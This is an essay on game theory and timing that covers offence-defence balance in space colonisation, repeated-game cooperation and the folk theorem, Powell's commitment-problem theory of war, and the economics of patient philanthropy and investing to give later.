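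According to a passage from the essay in Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026), an invasion fleet has to slow down when it arrives, so it must carry fuel for braking and more fuel to accelerate that fuel. While it brakes, its exhaust points towards the people it is attacking. The burn would probably last thousands of years, and nobody in the target galaxy could miss it.

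If Millidge is right, defence that takes few resources would protect people even from locusts, because locusts want to grow and a war that uses more resources than it gains would shrink them. He names two exceptions. An attacker who hates the defender might accept the losses, and a surprise attack might destroy a young civilisation with few resources if it has not prepared its defences. The second exception puts settlers at risk if they take time to reflect before building up their strength.

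Millidge, who stresses that he is not a physicist, claims that a laser could hit a target a few hundred kilometres wide in another galaxy. An anonymous critique, *SPACE-WARFARE-ANALYSIS*, disputes this because the beam would spread to millions of kilometres on the way. Both figures can be right, depending on the size of the laser. By a standard optical estimate, an array about twice as wide as the Earth would produce a spot millions of kilometres wide, while a spot a few hundred kilometres wide would need an array roughly as wide as the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Millidge assumes that the civilisations he describes can build on that scale.

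*In Defense of Space Offense* (Kleitz 2025) argues that space conflict between states favours whichever side takes the initiative, and that the best defence is an immediate counterattack. This could hold near the Earth but not between galaxies, because warning times between galaxies are much longer. If a projectile were launched from Andromeda at 99% of the speed of light, light from the launch would reach the Milky Way about 25,000 years before the projectile did.

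Some attacks might have no defence. The commenter on Carlsmith's talk who put the chance of defence dominance at about 80% also mentioned vacuum decay, a hypothetical event in which empty space collapses into a more stable state and destroys everything it reaches. If triggering it took few resources, a small group could end everything unless there were police everywhere. Ćirković thinks the physics is pure speculation. *What to do in a vulnerable universe* makes a similar point about weapons that travel faster than light, if they are possible, and adds that settling the galaxy would produce many civilisations that develop independently. If one in a billion would use such a weapon, a galaxy of ten billion civilisations would probably contain about ten of them. Easy defence against ordinary invasion would not help, since one successful attack would be enough.

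### Agreements

Competition can also end by agreement. In Wei Dai's game, both players would sign a treaty that divided the second galaxy equally and banned spending on the race, because each would then have a whole galaxy instead of three-quarters of one. Such a treaty is most useful for empty stars. If defence takes few resources, owners can already protect the stars they occupy, but defence doesn't prevent a race for stars that nobody holds yet.

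Timing is the main difficulty in ending competition. Hanson argues that the crucial period begins when independent groups can first travel between the stars. While the region around the Earth is still growing quickly, it can send richer and more advanced forces after anyone who leaves without permission. Once its growth slows, fast-moving colonists get too far ahead for threats or rewards to reach them. The colonists would then have to coordinate among themselves, and each would need to keep neighbours, descendants and even their own future selves from changing course.

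Shulman noted that a probe's instructions could require it to obey later orders sent from behind the front. As a partial solution, the parties could also include a treaty in their probes' instructions. Like Shulman's requirement, the treaty would barely slow the probes and would be protected against copying errors. The parties would have to inspect one another's probes before launch, because nobody could recall a probe without such instructions.

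Agreement among some competitors doesn't necessarily end the race. Hanson thinks intense competition could produce "threads", lines of colonists who cooperate with one another, keep outsiders away and avoid sending seeds to the same star. The best-organised threads would gradually take over more of the colonisation front, so cooperation within threads would intensify competition between them.

Bargaining may also favour reckless players. If one player in Wei Dai's game can convincingly threaten to put everything into the race, the other's best response would be to spend about a fifth of a galaxy and end up with 0.59 of one, so it would do better to accept any offer above that. The threatening player could therefore demand up to 1.41 of the two galaxies, although carrying out the threat would leave it with only 0.71, less than the 0.75 each gets from an ordinary race. Wei Dai made the general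 point about recklessness in the same discussion, and it supports Forethought's worry that reluctance to make threats is a handicap even when nobody carries one out.

Locusts would not sign any of these treaties. At Carlsmith's talk, an audience member proposed allowing every kind of value except theirs. Carlsmith said this narrow ban would help if locusts were the only serious threat, but that people would still have to check the other ways good values might lose. Enforcing even a narrow ban over great distances might take something like Bostrom's singleton. Ćirković similarly objects that if diversity in space leads to war, as Torres argues, then so does diversity on Earth, and the argument would justify repression here too.

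How much enforcement a treaty needs depends on the balance between attack and defense. If an attacker must use ten times as many resources as a defender, the parties could leave a few locusts alone and still use most of what they own. If attack takes fewer resources than defense, a single locust could force all the parties back into the arms race.

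## Whether patient agents cooperate in theory

Great powers or distant settlers may have no authority above them that can enforce a treaty. Game theorists have studied whether the parties can enforce one themselves, by threatening to stop cooperating with anyone who breaks it. The threat only works on someone who cares about the future, so in many models patience helps sustain cooperation. In other models, patient agents go to war when impatient ones would keep the peace.

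### A dilemma that repeats

Two states have promised each other to keep small armies. If both keep the promise, each gets a payoff of 3. If both break it, they spend heavily on arms and get 1 each. If only one breaks it, that state gets 5 and the other gets 0. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, with keeping the promise called "cooperating" and breaking it "defecting". They label the payoffs T (temptation, 5), R (reward, 3), P (punishment, 1) and S (sucker, 0).

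If the states choose only once, each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. So both defect and get 1, although both would get 3 if they cooperated. In a repeated game, they face the same choice many times and can respond to past conduct. Each can cooperate until the other defects and defect from then on, a strategy called grim trigger.

Let $\beta$ be a state's discount factor from one round to the next. A state that always cooperates gets $R$ in every round, which is worth $R/(1-\beta)$ in total. A state that defects gets $T$ once and $P$ in every later round. Cooperating is at least as good if

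$$\frac{R}{1-\beta} \;\ge\; T + \frac{\beta P}{1-\beta}, \qquad \text{which simplifies to} \qquad \beta \;\ge\; \frac{T-R}{T-P}.$$

With these payoffs the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. Cheating gains a state 2 points once and loses it 2 points in every later round, so it would cheat only if it gave the next round less than half the weight of this one.

A round lasts as long as it takes to notice a breach and respond. If that takes a year, almost anyone passes this test, since a factor of 0.5 means a discount rate of 100% a year. At a discount rate of 3%, the factor falls below 0.5 when a round lasts more than about 23 years, and at 1% when it lasts more than about 70. Settlers 1,000 light-years apart would take at least 1,000 years to learn of a breach, so they would need a rate below 0.07% to pass.

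The threshold also rises if the punishment is milder. If an arms race gave each state a payoff of 2.5 instead of 1, the threshold would be 0.8. A state that expects the relationship to end has less to lose by cheating. With yearly rounds and a 3% discount rate, a 50% chance each year that the relationship ends is enough to make cheating worthwhile.

Temporary retaliation can also sustain cooperation. If both states defect for two rounds after a breach and then return to cooperation, neither gains by cheating as long as $\beta$ is at least 0.62. This requires a little more patience than permanent retaliation, but an accident or misunderstanding no longer ends cooperation permanently.

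A last round that everyone knows about is more damaging to cooperation. Nobody can retaliate after it, so both players defect in it. Nothing they do in the round before can then affect the last one, so they defect in that round too, and so on back to the start. The lack of a last date kept the hospital founder in the previous section from ever spending, but here it helps, because a cheat can always be punished in a later round. A race for a finite number of galaxies, however, has a last round.

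### The folk theorem

Repeating a game can support many outcomes besides mutual defection. Game theorists call this result the folk theorem because they knew it for years before anyone published a proof. Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, proved a version for players who discount future payoffs. In a one-shot equilibrium, such as mutual defection, no player gains by changing their choice alone. Friedman showed that sufficiently patient players can sustain any outcome they all prefer to such an equilibrium by threatening to return to it for ever if anyone deviates.

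Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, extended this to a larger set of outcomes. Each player $i$ has a security level, the lowest payoff to which the others can hold it when it responds as well as it can:

$$\underline{v}_i = \min_{a_{-i}} \; \max_{a_i} \; g_i(a_i, a_{-i}).$$

Here $a_i$ is the player's own action, $a_{-i}$ is everyone else's, and $g_i$ is the player's payoff. Take any combination of average payoffs $(v_1, \dots, v_n)$ that the players could produce by some mixture of actions, with $v_i > \underline{v}_i$ for every player. The theorem is that, for some $\beta^* < 1$, the repeated game has an equilibrium with exactly those averages whenever $\beta$ is between $\beta^*$ and 1. The threats that sustain this equilibrium are credible, meaning that the players would want to carry them out.

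A threat to punish may not be credible, because punishing can hurt the punisher more than the offender. In the two-player proof, both sides punish each other for a fixed number of rounds after a breach and then return to the agreement. If either refuses to take part, the punishment starts again. With three or more players, those who punish an offender get a slightly better deal afterwards.

The theorem has four main assumptions:

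- The players face the same game in every round, and there is no known last round.
- They know one another's payoffs.
- They can see what everyone did in earlier rounds.
- There are only two players, or their payoffs can vary independently enough for the others to reward or punish one player without doing the same to the rest.

Fudenberg and Maskin show why the last assumption matters with an example of three players who always receive identical payoffs. Any two of them could hold the third's payoff to zero, but only by getting zero themselves, and in every equilibrium each player averages at least a quarter of a point.

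They also relax the first two assumptions. Suppose the game has a known last round, but each player thinks there is a small chance that the other is "crazy", for example someone who retaliates even when it no longer makes sense. A sane player may then behave well for most of a long game to avoid provoking the other. But the result depends on which kind of craziness the players suspect. By choosing the kind, Fudenberg and Maskin can support any outcome that the endless version of a two-player game would allow.

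### What the theorem leaves open

The folk theorem shows that patient agents can cooperate but doesn't predict whether they will. Two states that always defect are also in equilibrium, however patient they are, because neither gains by disarming alone. *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games* (Benoît and Krishna, 1996) describes the set of possible outcomes as essentially unrestricted. *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette) quotes a later paper in which Fudenberg and Maskin themselves call the theory "somewhat disappointing" because it makes no sharp predictions. Laboratory tests, described in a later section, can show which outcomes people tend to reach.

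Some of the possible outcomes are extortionate, and patience can make a state easier to exploit. Suppose the stronger-willed of the two states insists on a five-round cycle. Both cooperate in two rounds, and in the other three it defects while its neighbour cooperates. It averages 4.2 points a round and its neighbour 1.2. If any departure from the cycle leads to permanent mutual defection, which gives each state 1 point a round, the neighbour will accept the cycle if its discount factor is at least about 0.95. With yearly rounds, a neighbour that discounts at 3% would accept, whereas one that discounts at 10% would break the cycle, taking 5 points once and 1 point a round afterwards.

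Agreements can also hurt people who aren't part of them. Two petrol stations on the same road face a prisoner's dilemma because each can win the other's customers by cutting prices. If both owners are patient, the threat of a price war can sustain their cooperation and keep prices high for drivers.

### When patience makes war attractive

In a repeated game, a player who cheats gains once, and then everyone faces the same choice again. War can be different, because the victor may be permanently stronger. Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996), in *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?*, model conflict over time and find that the parties waste more when they care more about the future. Waste also rises with the potential growth rate of resources, the parties' initial wealth and the effectiveness of conflict. All four factors could be high in a contest between wealthy, patient civilisations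 for unclaimed galaxies.

In their model, patient rivals arm more heavily. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000), in *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information*, explain why such rivals might also fight, even if neither misjudges the other. A settlement divides what is available today, but by settling, each side gives up the chance of a permanent advantage whose benefits compound. Skaperdas (2006) contrasts fighting with "armed peace", which tends to preserve the status quo.

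Suppose two equal powers share an income of 100 a year. Each gets 50 and spends 20 on deterring the other, which leaves 30. A war would last ten years, leave neither side anything to use during that time, and permanently destroy a fifth of the income. Each has an even chance of winning. The winner would have 80 a year and need no army, and the loser would have nothing, so each can expect an average of 40 a year after the war. The table shows what peace and war are each worth today.

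| Discount rate | Armed peace | War |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 630 | 516 |
| 3% | 1,030 | 1,022 |
| 1% | 3,030 | 3,657 |

A power that discounts the future at 3% narrowly prefers peace, while one that discounts it at 1% strongly prefers war. Two powers that discount at 1% could not settle by dividing what is left after paying for their armies, because each would want at least 36 a year to stay at peace and only 60 is left. Both would do better by disarming, which would give each 50. The folk theorem suggests they could stay disarmed if each could see the other rearming in time to respond. But if a surprise attack on a disarmed neighbour would win outright, nobody would be left to retaliate.

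The example assumes that a power values an even chance of 80 or nothing as much as a certain 40. A power that got the same satisfaction from each doubling of its income, as the savers in the first section do, would never risk being left with nothing. The agents most tempted by war are therefore patient ones who value each extra unit of resources as much as the first. Forethought also found these agents the hardest to trade with.

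US President Dwight Eisenhower considered a similar problem in a 1953 letter, quoted in Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). He feared that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely would drive the United States either to war or into some form of dictatorship. He wrote that the government might have to consider whether its duty to future generations required it to start a war at the best moment, though the United States did not start one.

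### Shifting power

Powell's main argument concerns a state that expects to become weaker than its rival. Suppose it has a 70% chance of winning a war today but only a 40% chance in ten years, and that either war would destroy a tenth of what the two are fighting over. If it fights now, it can expect 63% of the total from then on. If it waits, it can get at most everything for ten years and 46% after that, because its rival could then expect 54% by fighting and would accept no less.

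The declining state prefers to fight now if it values the next decade at least 0.69 times as much as this one. At a discount rate of 3% the weight is 0.74, so it fights. At 5% it is 0.61, so the state takes everything for ten years and accepts the decline. The more patient state goes to war because it cares more about what happens after those ten years.

There are still bargains that both would prefer. The rising state can expect only 27% from a war today, so both would be better off if the declining state received, say, 68% permanently. But the rising state has every reason to break that promise once it is strong, and both know this. Powell calls this a commitment problem. If $p$ is the rising state's chance of winning, $\Delta$ is the amount by which it is about to rise and $d$ is the share that war destroys, a sufficiently patient declining state prefers war whenever

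$$\Delta\,(1-d) > d.$$

The shift has to be large and quick compared with the damage of war. In the example, the left side is 0.27 and the right side is 0.1. The same reasoning applies to the advantage of striking first, since a state that negotiates gives up that advantage to its opponent.

It also applies to concessions that strengthen whoever receives them. Powell's examples include the Golan Heights in 1967 and the Munich crisis of 1938, when Britain, France and Italy agreed that Germany could take part of Czechoslovakia. A state may keep making small concessions and never fight if each one strengthens the other side only a little, but a patient state may refuse and go to war if giving up a mountain pass or a river would suddenly change the military balance.

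Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, objects that the rising state could agree to limit its own future power, for example by accepting a demilitarised zone or giving up an armaments programme. In his model, power shifts never lead to war if the parties can negotiate over the sources of their power. This brings back the problem of inspection, because each state must be able to check that its rival has kept to the limits. In models like Powell's, rising states should keep the peace and wait, but Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, describe Germany and Japan in the Second World War as weak, rising states that went to war.

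### Bargaining with people who want to spend

In a paper on the theory of war, Baliga and Sjostrom cite an old observation by two other economists that both sides would usually be better off if the expected loser paid the expected winner instead of fighting. This gives instrumental acquirers a strong reason to negotiate. Suppose one side wants hospitals and the other wants nature reserves, the first has a 60% chance of winning a war, and war would destroy a tenth of everything. On average, fighting would give them 54% and 36% of the original total. Any peaceful division that gives the first side between 54% and 64% is better for both.

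This holds even if they want something they can't divide, such as a holy city. Powell points out that they could draw lots for it, giving each side the same chance it would have of winning a war, and so avoid the destruction. The difficulty is getting the loser to accept the result.

Different aims also give the two sides more to offer each other, as in Forethought's discussion of trade. The side that wants hospitals might give up land if the other side promised to build hospitals.

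### Bargaining with people who want to hold

A miser doesn't want war to destroy wealth either, so he has the same reason to settle. In the example, he would accept a settlement between 54% and 64%, just as the first side would. Terminal acquirers can therefore bargain over shares. But others can offer them only resources, which everyone else wants too, and they have no reason to agree to stop acquiring.

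Suppose a miser and a founder who runs hospitals along the way sign a permanent peace and start with equal wealth. His grows by 5% a year and hers by 4%, the same rates as for the outsourcers and the hobbyists earlier, so her share shrinks. If military strength follows wealth, his chance of winning a war rises by about a quarter of a percentage point in the first year. That shift is far too small to meet Powell's condition, so she has no reason to fight, and each year she concedes a little more. They keep the peace, but selection continues as it would without a treaty.

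She could ask for a levy like Bostrom's, which would keep their shares equal and let both grow at 4.5%. He could instead fight a war that would destroy a tenth of their combined wealth and give him an even chance of winning the rest. On average, war would leave him with 45% of the original total, growing at 5%, which would exceed his half under the levy after about 22 years. If he cares only about his average holdings in the distant future, he prefers war, but a miser who was afraid of losing everything would pay the levy.

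A founder who planned to spend nothing for 200 years could make the same calculation, so the danger comes partly from patience and partly from indifference to risk. Unlike the miser, she could be offered hospitals instead of wealth.

Patience does not make a locust cooperate, because it likes the threatened punishment. Suppose it enjoys a race, so it gets 4 points instead of 1 when both sides defect, 3 when both hold back, and 5 when it alone defects. Cooperation then requires a discount factor of at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 4), or 2, but no discount factor can exceed 1. The locust will therefore defect however patient it is. An agreement would not stop it, though strong defences might.

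Learning more about such an opponent can make war more likely. Powell describes how Britain made growing concessions to Hitler in the 1930s while it was unsure what he wanted. After Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, the British government grew more confident that it could not satisfy him on terms it would accept. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he saw no way of "accommodating him".

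### Those with nothing to offer

Under the folk theorem, an equilibrium must give each player more than its security level, and in Powell's models each side gets at least what it could secure by fighting. Neither result guarantees much to those who can secure nothing. Suppose two great powers share a region with an island that has no army and produces nothing they need. The island's security level is zero, so it gets a third of everything in some equilibria and almost nothing in others. Animals and future people are worse off still, because they aren't players and cannot retaliate.

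Peace between the powers would spare the island from being a battlefield, but it might also remove some of the island's protection, because a small country can sometimes play two rivals off against each other. At Munich, governments agreed to preserve the peace at the expense of Czechoslovakia, which was excluded from the talks even though it had an army and allies.

Weak parties do better if they are useful, as workers and taxpayers are to the governments in *Gradual Disempowerment*, or if someone powerful values them for their own sake. Suppose one of the two powers cares about the islanders. It can offer the other a little territory elsewhere in exchange for leaving them alone, and even a selfish power would accept if that territory were worth more to it than the island. People who care about the weak could then protect many of them with a small share of the world's resources.

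The same concern gives a ruthless power something to threaten. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a state can always secure at least 1 point a round. If its rival can also mistreat islanders the state cares about, lowering the state's payoff by 3 points a round, the state's security level falls to −2. The equilibria then include some in which the state gives up nearly everything it has to keep the islanders safe. This is a formal version of Forethought's worry about threats. Patience does not remove the problem, because the folk theorem allows these outcomes when the players are patient enough.

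## Giving now or investing to give later

A donor faces a small version of the choice in the earlier models, whether to spend her money now or gather more first and spend it later. Patient philanthropy means investing charitable money for a long time, possibly centuries, in order to do more good with it. Hanson suggested saving on that timescale, and the economist Philip Trammell then turned the suggestion into a formal theory. Because real donors make this choice, researchers have tried to quantify it.

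### A rule for waiting another year

The hospital founder's condition for waiting also works, with a small change, for a donor who doesn't discount the future but expects a pound to achieve less each year. If $r$ is the yearly return after inflation, $h$ the yearly chance that her fund fails or its aims drift, and $d$ the yearly fall in what a pound achieves, waiting does more good on average as long as

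$$(1+r)(1-h)(1-d) > 1.$$

With a return of 5% and both other figures at 2%, the product is 1.008, so the donor should wait. If the risk $h$ is 3%, the product is 0.998, and she should give now. The break-even risk is about 2.8%. Over a century of compounding, waiting does 2.3 times as much good as giving now if the risk is 2%, and 0.83 times as much if it is 3%. If the product always stays above 1, the rule implies that she should wait forever, which is the missing-last-date problem again.

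At a 2% yearly risk, the fund has a 13% chance of lasting the century and achieving about 17 times as much as it would have at the start. Otherwise it achieves nothing, so the average is 2.3. Waiting therefore suits only a donor who, like the hospital founder, cares about the average.

Uncertainty about $h$ favours waiting. If the donor thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 1% or 3%, waiting a century does 3.6 times as much good on average as giving now, compared with 2.3 times if she were sure the risk was 2%. This is because the gain from waiting if the risk is 1% outweighs the loss if it is 3%.

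The rule treats a fund as a total loss once its aims have drifted. This understates the fund's value if the trustees only switch from fighting malaria to supporting opera, and overstates it if they start funding something the donor would have hated.

### Why impatience rewards those who wait

*RPTP Is a Strong Reason to Consider Giving Later* explains why a patient donor might expect the product to exceed one. RPTP, the "rate of pure time preference", is the part of a discount rate that reflects impatience alone. Suppose investors accept a return of 7% a year and discount their own future welfare by 2% a year. If they are indifferent between spending and saving, the cost of producing a given amount of welfare must be rising by only about 5% a year. A donor who does not share their impatience can invest at 7% and do about 2% more good by giving next year.

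Trammell illustrates the same point with land in a podcast interview about patient philanthropy (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris 2020). A hundred-year lease costs about 90% as much as owning the land. A patient buyer can therefore buy land, sell a hundred-year lease on it, and control it after the first century for about 10% of the price. If the same ratio held for the next hundred years, control from year 200 onwards would cost about 1%. He does not claim that land is the best investment.

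These gains exist only while most people are impatient. As patient savers come to own more of the market, interest rates fall and the reward for waiting shrinks.

*Two arguments against patient philanthropy* disputes that any of this helps the poor. If a donor gives $10 billion to poor people today and they invest it at 7%, they will have $8.68 trillion in a hundred years. If the donor invests it for them instead, they will end up with the same amount. In practice they would probably spend the money on food, shelter and medicine, which the essay takes as a sign that they need it now. Few of them would want a foundation to take half their income and invest it for them for twenty years.

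Trammell replied that donors should do what is best for people and their descendants, and so should be more patient than the recipients would be. His reply is stronger for descendants, who have no say in what today's recipients spend, than for the recipients, who may have good reasons to want medicine this year.

### A patient donor among impatient ones

A donor's best timing also depends on what other donors do. Trammell (2024), in *Dynamic Public Good Provision under Time Preference Heterogeneity*, models two donors who fund the same cause and differ only in their discount rates. Each has a fixed fund that earns a steady return, and each can see what the other has spent and adjust its own spending in response.

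Suppose each donor has £10 million, earns 5% a year and wants to pay for malaria research. She discounts the future at 3% and he discounts it at 1%. Every doubling of their combined yearly spending adds the same amount of good. In the outcome that Trammell treats as the natural baseline, she spends about 5% of her fund in the first year and runs out of money after 31 years. He gives nothing until then. By that time his fund has grown more than fourfold, and he spends 1% of it every year from then on.

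The patient donor waits because a pound given in the first year would join the large sum the other donor is already giving, while a pound he keeps can be spent after her money runs out. On her own she would spend 3% a year and never run out, but because she knows he will take over, she spends faster and leaves the later years to him. If both had to fix their plans at the start without seeing each other's, her money would last 46 years.

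| Patient donor's share of the money at the start | Years before he gives anything |
|---|---|
| 50% | 31 |
| 10% | 90 |
| 1% | 168 |

Even a tiny difference in patience produces this split. If the two discounted at 1.1% and 1%, he would still give nothing for the first 63 years. If they discounted at exactly the same rate, any division of the spending between them would be stable, as long as the total was right. Donors do differ in patience. In a 2023 survey of the effective altruism community, whose members try to do as much good as possible with their money and time, 44% of the 377 people who answered a question about time preference gave no extra weight to the present. Another 10% reported a discount rate of 5% a year or more.

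The split is also inefficient. In the example, total spending on malaria research drops by almost half on the day she runs out of money, and both donors would prefer a smoother path. Trammell shows that they could sustain any outcome both prefer to the split by threatening to return to it if either departs from the plan. As with the folk theorem, this leaves it unclear which outcome real donors would reach.

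Trammell argues that the lasting benefits of spending on schools or research don't give patient donors a reason to give early, because a donor who doesn't build a school today can build more schools later. If an impatient donor is indifferent between one school now and two in twenty years, a more patient donor will prefer the two. He proves that this split, in which impatient donors give first and patient donors wait, holds under broad conditions when donors choose their plans at the same time. He does not extend the proof to donors who can watch each other and adjust.

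### Laws that force donors to spend

American charitable foundations must pay out at least 5% of their assets each year. Some people want a similar rule for donor-advised funds, accounts in which donors set aside money for charity before deciding who will receive it. These accounts held almost $150 billion when Trammell wrote, and a 2021 US Senate bill would have required payouts from them. Critics see the slow payouts as hoarding or tax avoidance. In Trammell's model, a generous donor who thinks others are spending too quickly would also delay giving.

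Such a rule can make a patient donor's fund nearly worthless to him. Suppose the law made both malaria donors spend at least 3% of their funds each year, and the patient one began with a tenth of the money. Trammell's equations imply that he would rather lose about 99% of his fund than obey. His early gifts would add little to the other donor's, so he values his fund almost entirely for what it can do in the distant years after she has stopped giving. The calculation overstates the value of being free to wait, because it assumes his fund can never fail.

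The critics still have a point, because a donor who never meant to give would behave exactly like a patient donor for decades. Even with a model of rational waiting, an observer couldn't tell the two apart from their financial accounts. A payout rule would keep both from holding on to all their money.

### How much to spend each year

The waiting rule treats every pound as equally useful, however much the donor gives. That is roughly true of a small gift to a large cause. A large donor uses up the best opportunities first, so she should spread her giving over time. The formula for this goes back to Ramsey, and *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* gives it in the form that Trammell worked out. The share of the fund to spend each year is

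$$\alpha = \frac{r\gamma - r + \delta}{\gamma}.$$

Here $\delta$ is the donor's discount rate, and $\gamma$ measures how quickly extra spending loses its value. When $\gamma$ is 0.5, a budget four times as large does twice as much good. When it is 1, each doubling of the budget adds the same amount of good. When it is 2, each doubling halves the gap between the good done and an upper limit. The table shows the yearly spending rate for a fund that earns 5% a year after subtracting any rise in the cost of doing good.

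| Discount rate | $\gamma=0.5$ | $\gamma=1$ | $\gamma=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | no best rate | no best rate | 2.5% |
| 1% | no best rate | 1% | 3% |
| 3% | 1% | 3% | 4% |

Where the table shows no best rate, spending more slowly always looks better, as it does for the hospital founder. This happens only to patient donors whose extra spending keeps most of its value.

A donor who cares equally about every generation can still have a positive discount rate $\delta$, because her fund may not last. *Reverse-engineering the philanthropic discount rate* calculates this rate from the annual chances of existential catastrophe, expropriation and value drift. If these add up to 3% and $\gamma$ is 1, she should spend 3% of the fund a year, even if she doesn't discount the future for its own sake. Trammell (2020), in *Discounting for patient philanthropists*, lets the cost of the good, the interest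 rate and the discount rate change over time, so a donor can plan to spend more when conditions favour it.

### How likely a fund is to fail

Nobody has measured these risks for a fund designed to wait for centuries. *Reverse-engineering the philanthropic discount rate* says that people can only speculate about each risk. It proposes starting from the discount rates implied by market returns and adjusting for how philanthropists differ from ordinary investors, but this adjustment is also partly a guess.

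In 2020 a researcher at Founders Pledge, an organisation that advises its members on giving, collected reference points for the yearly risks to a fund. Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe this century works out at about 0.2% a year, which is the minimum risk for any fund. About 4% of American non-profit organisations close each year. Studies of people in the effective altruism community suggested that about 10% a year drift away from its values. For a committed donor who uses legal safeguards, the researcher's best guess was 2% a year for drift in the near term. A commenter proposed adding 1% a year for loss, since wars, hyperinflation and revolutions can wipe out a fund without ending humanity, and the researcher largely agreed.

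| Yearly risk | Where the figure comes from | Good done by waiting 50 years, compared with giving now |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | Existential catastrophe alone | 3.8 |
| 2% | Best guess for value drift | 1.5 |
| 3% | Value drift plus 1% for loss | 0.91 |
| 4% | Closure of US non-profits | 0.54 |
| 10% | Drift among individuals | 0.02 |

The last column uses a 5% return and a 2% yearly fall in what a pound achieves. The best guesses fall on both sides of the break-even point, so we can't decide whether to wait from these figures alone. The 4% and 10% rates are probably too high for a well-designed fund. Many charities close because they can't raise money, but a fund with its own capital doesn't need to raise any, and one person can change her mind more easily than a board bound by a charter.

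The risk probably also depends on the size of the fund. *Two arguments against patient philanthropy* puts the chance that governments would outlaw such foundations at about 100% if the foundations tried to gather as much wealth and power as compound interest implies. It also cites the philosopher David Thorstad's claim that patient philanthropy is already illegal in most Western democracies. Defenders answer that a fund can reconsider each year and start spending as the threat grows, and that it could grow a great deal before it matched the biggest foundations. But a fund that has to spend before it worries anybody will never own most of the world's resources, whatever its aims.

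A charter that nobody can change protects its founder's aims from drift, but it also preserves her mistakes. Letting the trustees choose their own successors is one compromise, but the aims may then shift with each choice.

### What money will achieve later

The good that a pound achieves can rise over time as well as fall. Two centuries ago nobody could have known that mosquito nets prevent malaria, and Trammell expects future donors to know similar things that we don't. If people learn quickly enough, $d$ is negative and waiting becomes much more attractive.

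Founders Pledge's *Investing to give report* (2020) compares giving $1 million now with investing it in shares for ten years and then giving it. It multiplies three factors: the financial return, the chance that the money still goes to good causes, and the change in how much the best causes achieve. For a donor who cares about the long-term future, it estimates a 70% chance that waiting does more good. On average, waiting does an estimated nine times as much good as giving now, with a 90% range from a tenth as much to almost forty times as much.

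Investment returns account for most of the 70%. The ninefold average comes mainly from a small chance that research will discover something far better to fund. Many of the experts Founders Pledge surveyed saw a meaningful chance of a more than tenfold improvement within ten years. A tenfold improvement equals about 26% a year, far more than shares are likely to earn. Founders Pledge acknowledges that the experts were not unanimous and that its survey had important limitations. The gain is smaller for causes with more research behind them. For donors who want to reduce animal suffering, waiting did 4.2 times as much good on average as giving now. For donors who want to help people alive today, it did 2.1 times as much, with only a 50% chance of beating giving now.

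A commenter on an early version of the model pointed out that it sampled the growth of funds and the decline in good opportunities independently. In some simulations, money for a small field therefore multiplied many times while each extra pound remained as useful as before. That is very unlikely, because a field with so much more money would soon fund its best projects. A few such simulations can raise the average a great deal, so the ninefold figure is less reliable than the 70%.

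Founders Pledge thought value drift and loss mattered least of its three factors, because a fund could legally bind itself to give only to charity and keep its assets separate from its parent organisation. A 2% yearly risk lowers the fund's expected value by 18% over ten years, which supports this ranking. Over 200 years the same risk lowers it by 98%, so advice about waiting a decade does not apply to waiting for centuries.

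Giving money away can also be a way of investing it. A donor who pays for research, or persuades others to save for the same cause, may leave that cause with more resources than buying shares would have. Founders Pledge thinks such gifts might match or beat financial investment. This weakens the contrast between spending and gathering resources, so a donor who gives everything away this year may still be acting patiently.

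Critics forecast the opposite, that money given later will achieve less. *Two arguments against patient philanthropy* compares spending $10 billion now with spending $8.68 trillion in 2126. Saving a life today costs up to $5,500, so $10 billion would save at least 1.8 million lives. If the poorest countries become as rich as the United States is now, saving a life there may cost $7.5 million, and $8.68 trillion would then save only 1.16 million.

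The essay acknowledges that this result is very sensitive to its assumptions. If saving a life in 2126 cost less than about $4.8 million, waiting would save more lives. If shares returned 5% a year instead of 7%, waiting would save only about 175,000 lives. Trammell accepts that giving now may be better than waiting exactly a hundred years, that the yearly risk of expropriation may be significant, and that investment returns may sometimes fall below economic growth. He claims only that some future date is probably a better time to give than the present, at least until patient donors control a large share of the funding. The essay's author replied that no argument about patient philanthropy should rest on numbers that nobody can know.

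### Whether the present is unusually influential

MacAskill asked in a 2019 essay whether we live at the most influential time in history. *Long-term investment fund at Founders Pledge* lists Trammell's early work and the discussion of this essay among the things that prompted the idea of a fund. Someone who knew only that humanity would last for 10,000 centuries would put the chance that this century is the most influential at one in 10,000. Trammell compares giving now to helping whoever happens to pass you in the street. Some later moment probably offers a better use for the money, just as somebody elsewhere probably needs it more.

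However, people know more about this century than its position in a sequence. Humanity has recently acquired weapons that could destroy it, and its economy is growing unusually fast. People who live early also have more of the future left to influence. Even so, most of these arguments apply to a whole century or two, so they give a donor little reason to prefer this year to the next.

The fund also has to survive until the better moment arrives. If it has a 2% chance of being lost each year, its chance of lasting 1,000 years is about one in 600 million, and even at 0.2% a year it is only about 13%. A donor today therefore can't count on her fund reaching a more influential century around the year 50,000. Her case for waiting requires such a century within the next few generations, which is a much stronger claim than that one will come eventually.

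Donors who wait for a better moment to give need a way to recognise it. When COVID-19 spread in 2020, Trammell advised patient donors against spending more on it, because he expected most of the damage to fall within a few years, and governments and impatient donors were willing to pay to reduce that damage. He would save patient money for crises with unusually long-lasting effects, or for better preparation against future crises. Founders Pledge launched its Patient Philanthropy Fund in 2021 with $1 million and a goal of $100 million within ten years. The fund invests everything by default, for centuries if necessary, until its managers find an exceptional opportunity to protect the long-term future.

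### What fast AI progress changes

Expectations about AI can change every number in the waiting rule. *Two arguments against patient philanthropy* lists assumptions about transformative AI among the things the case for waiting depends on. It adds that new technologies may end global poverty within a century, before a patient fund has spent anything on it.

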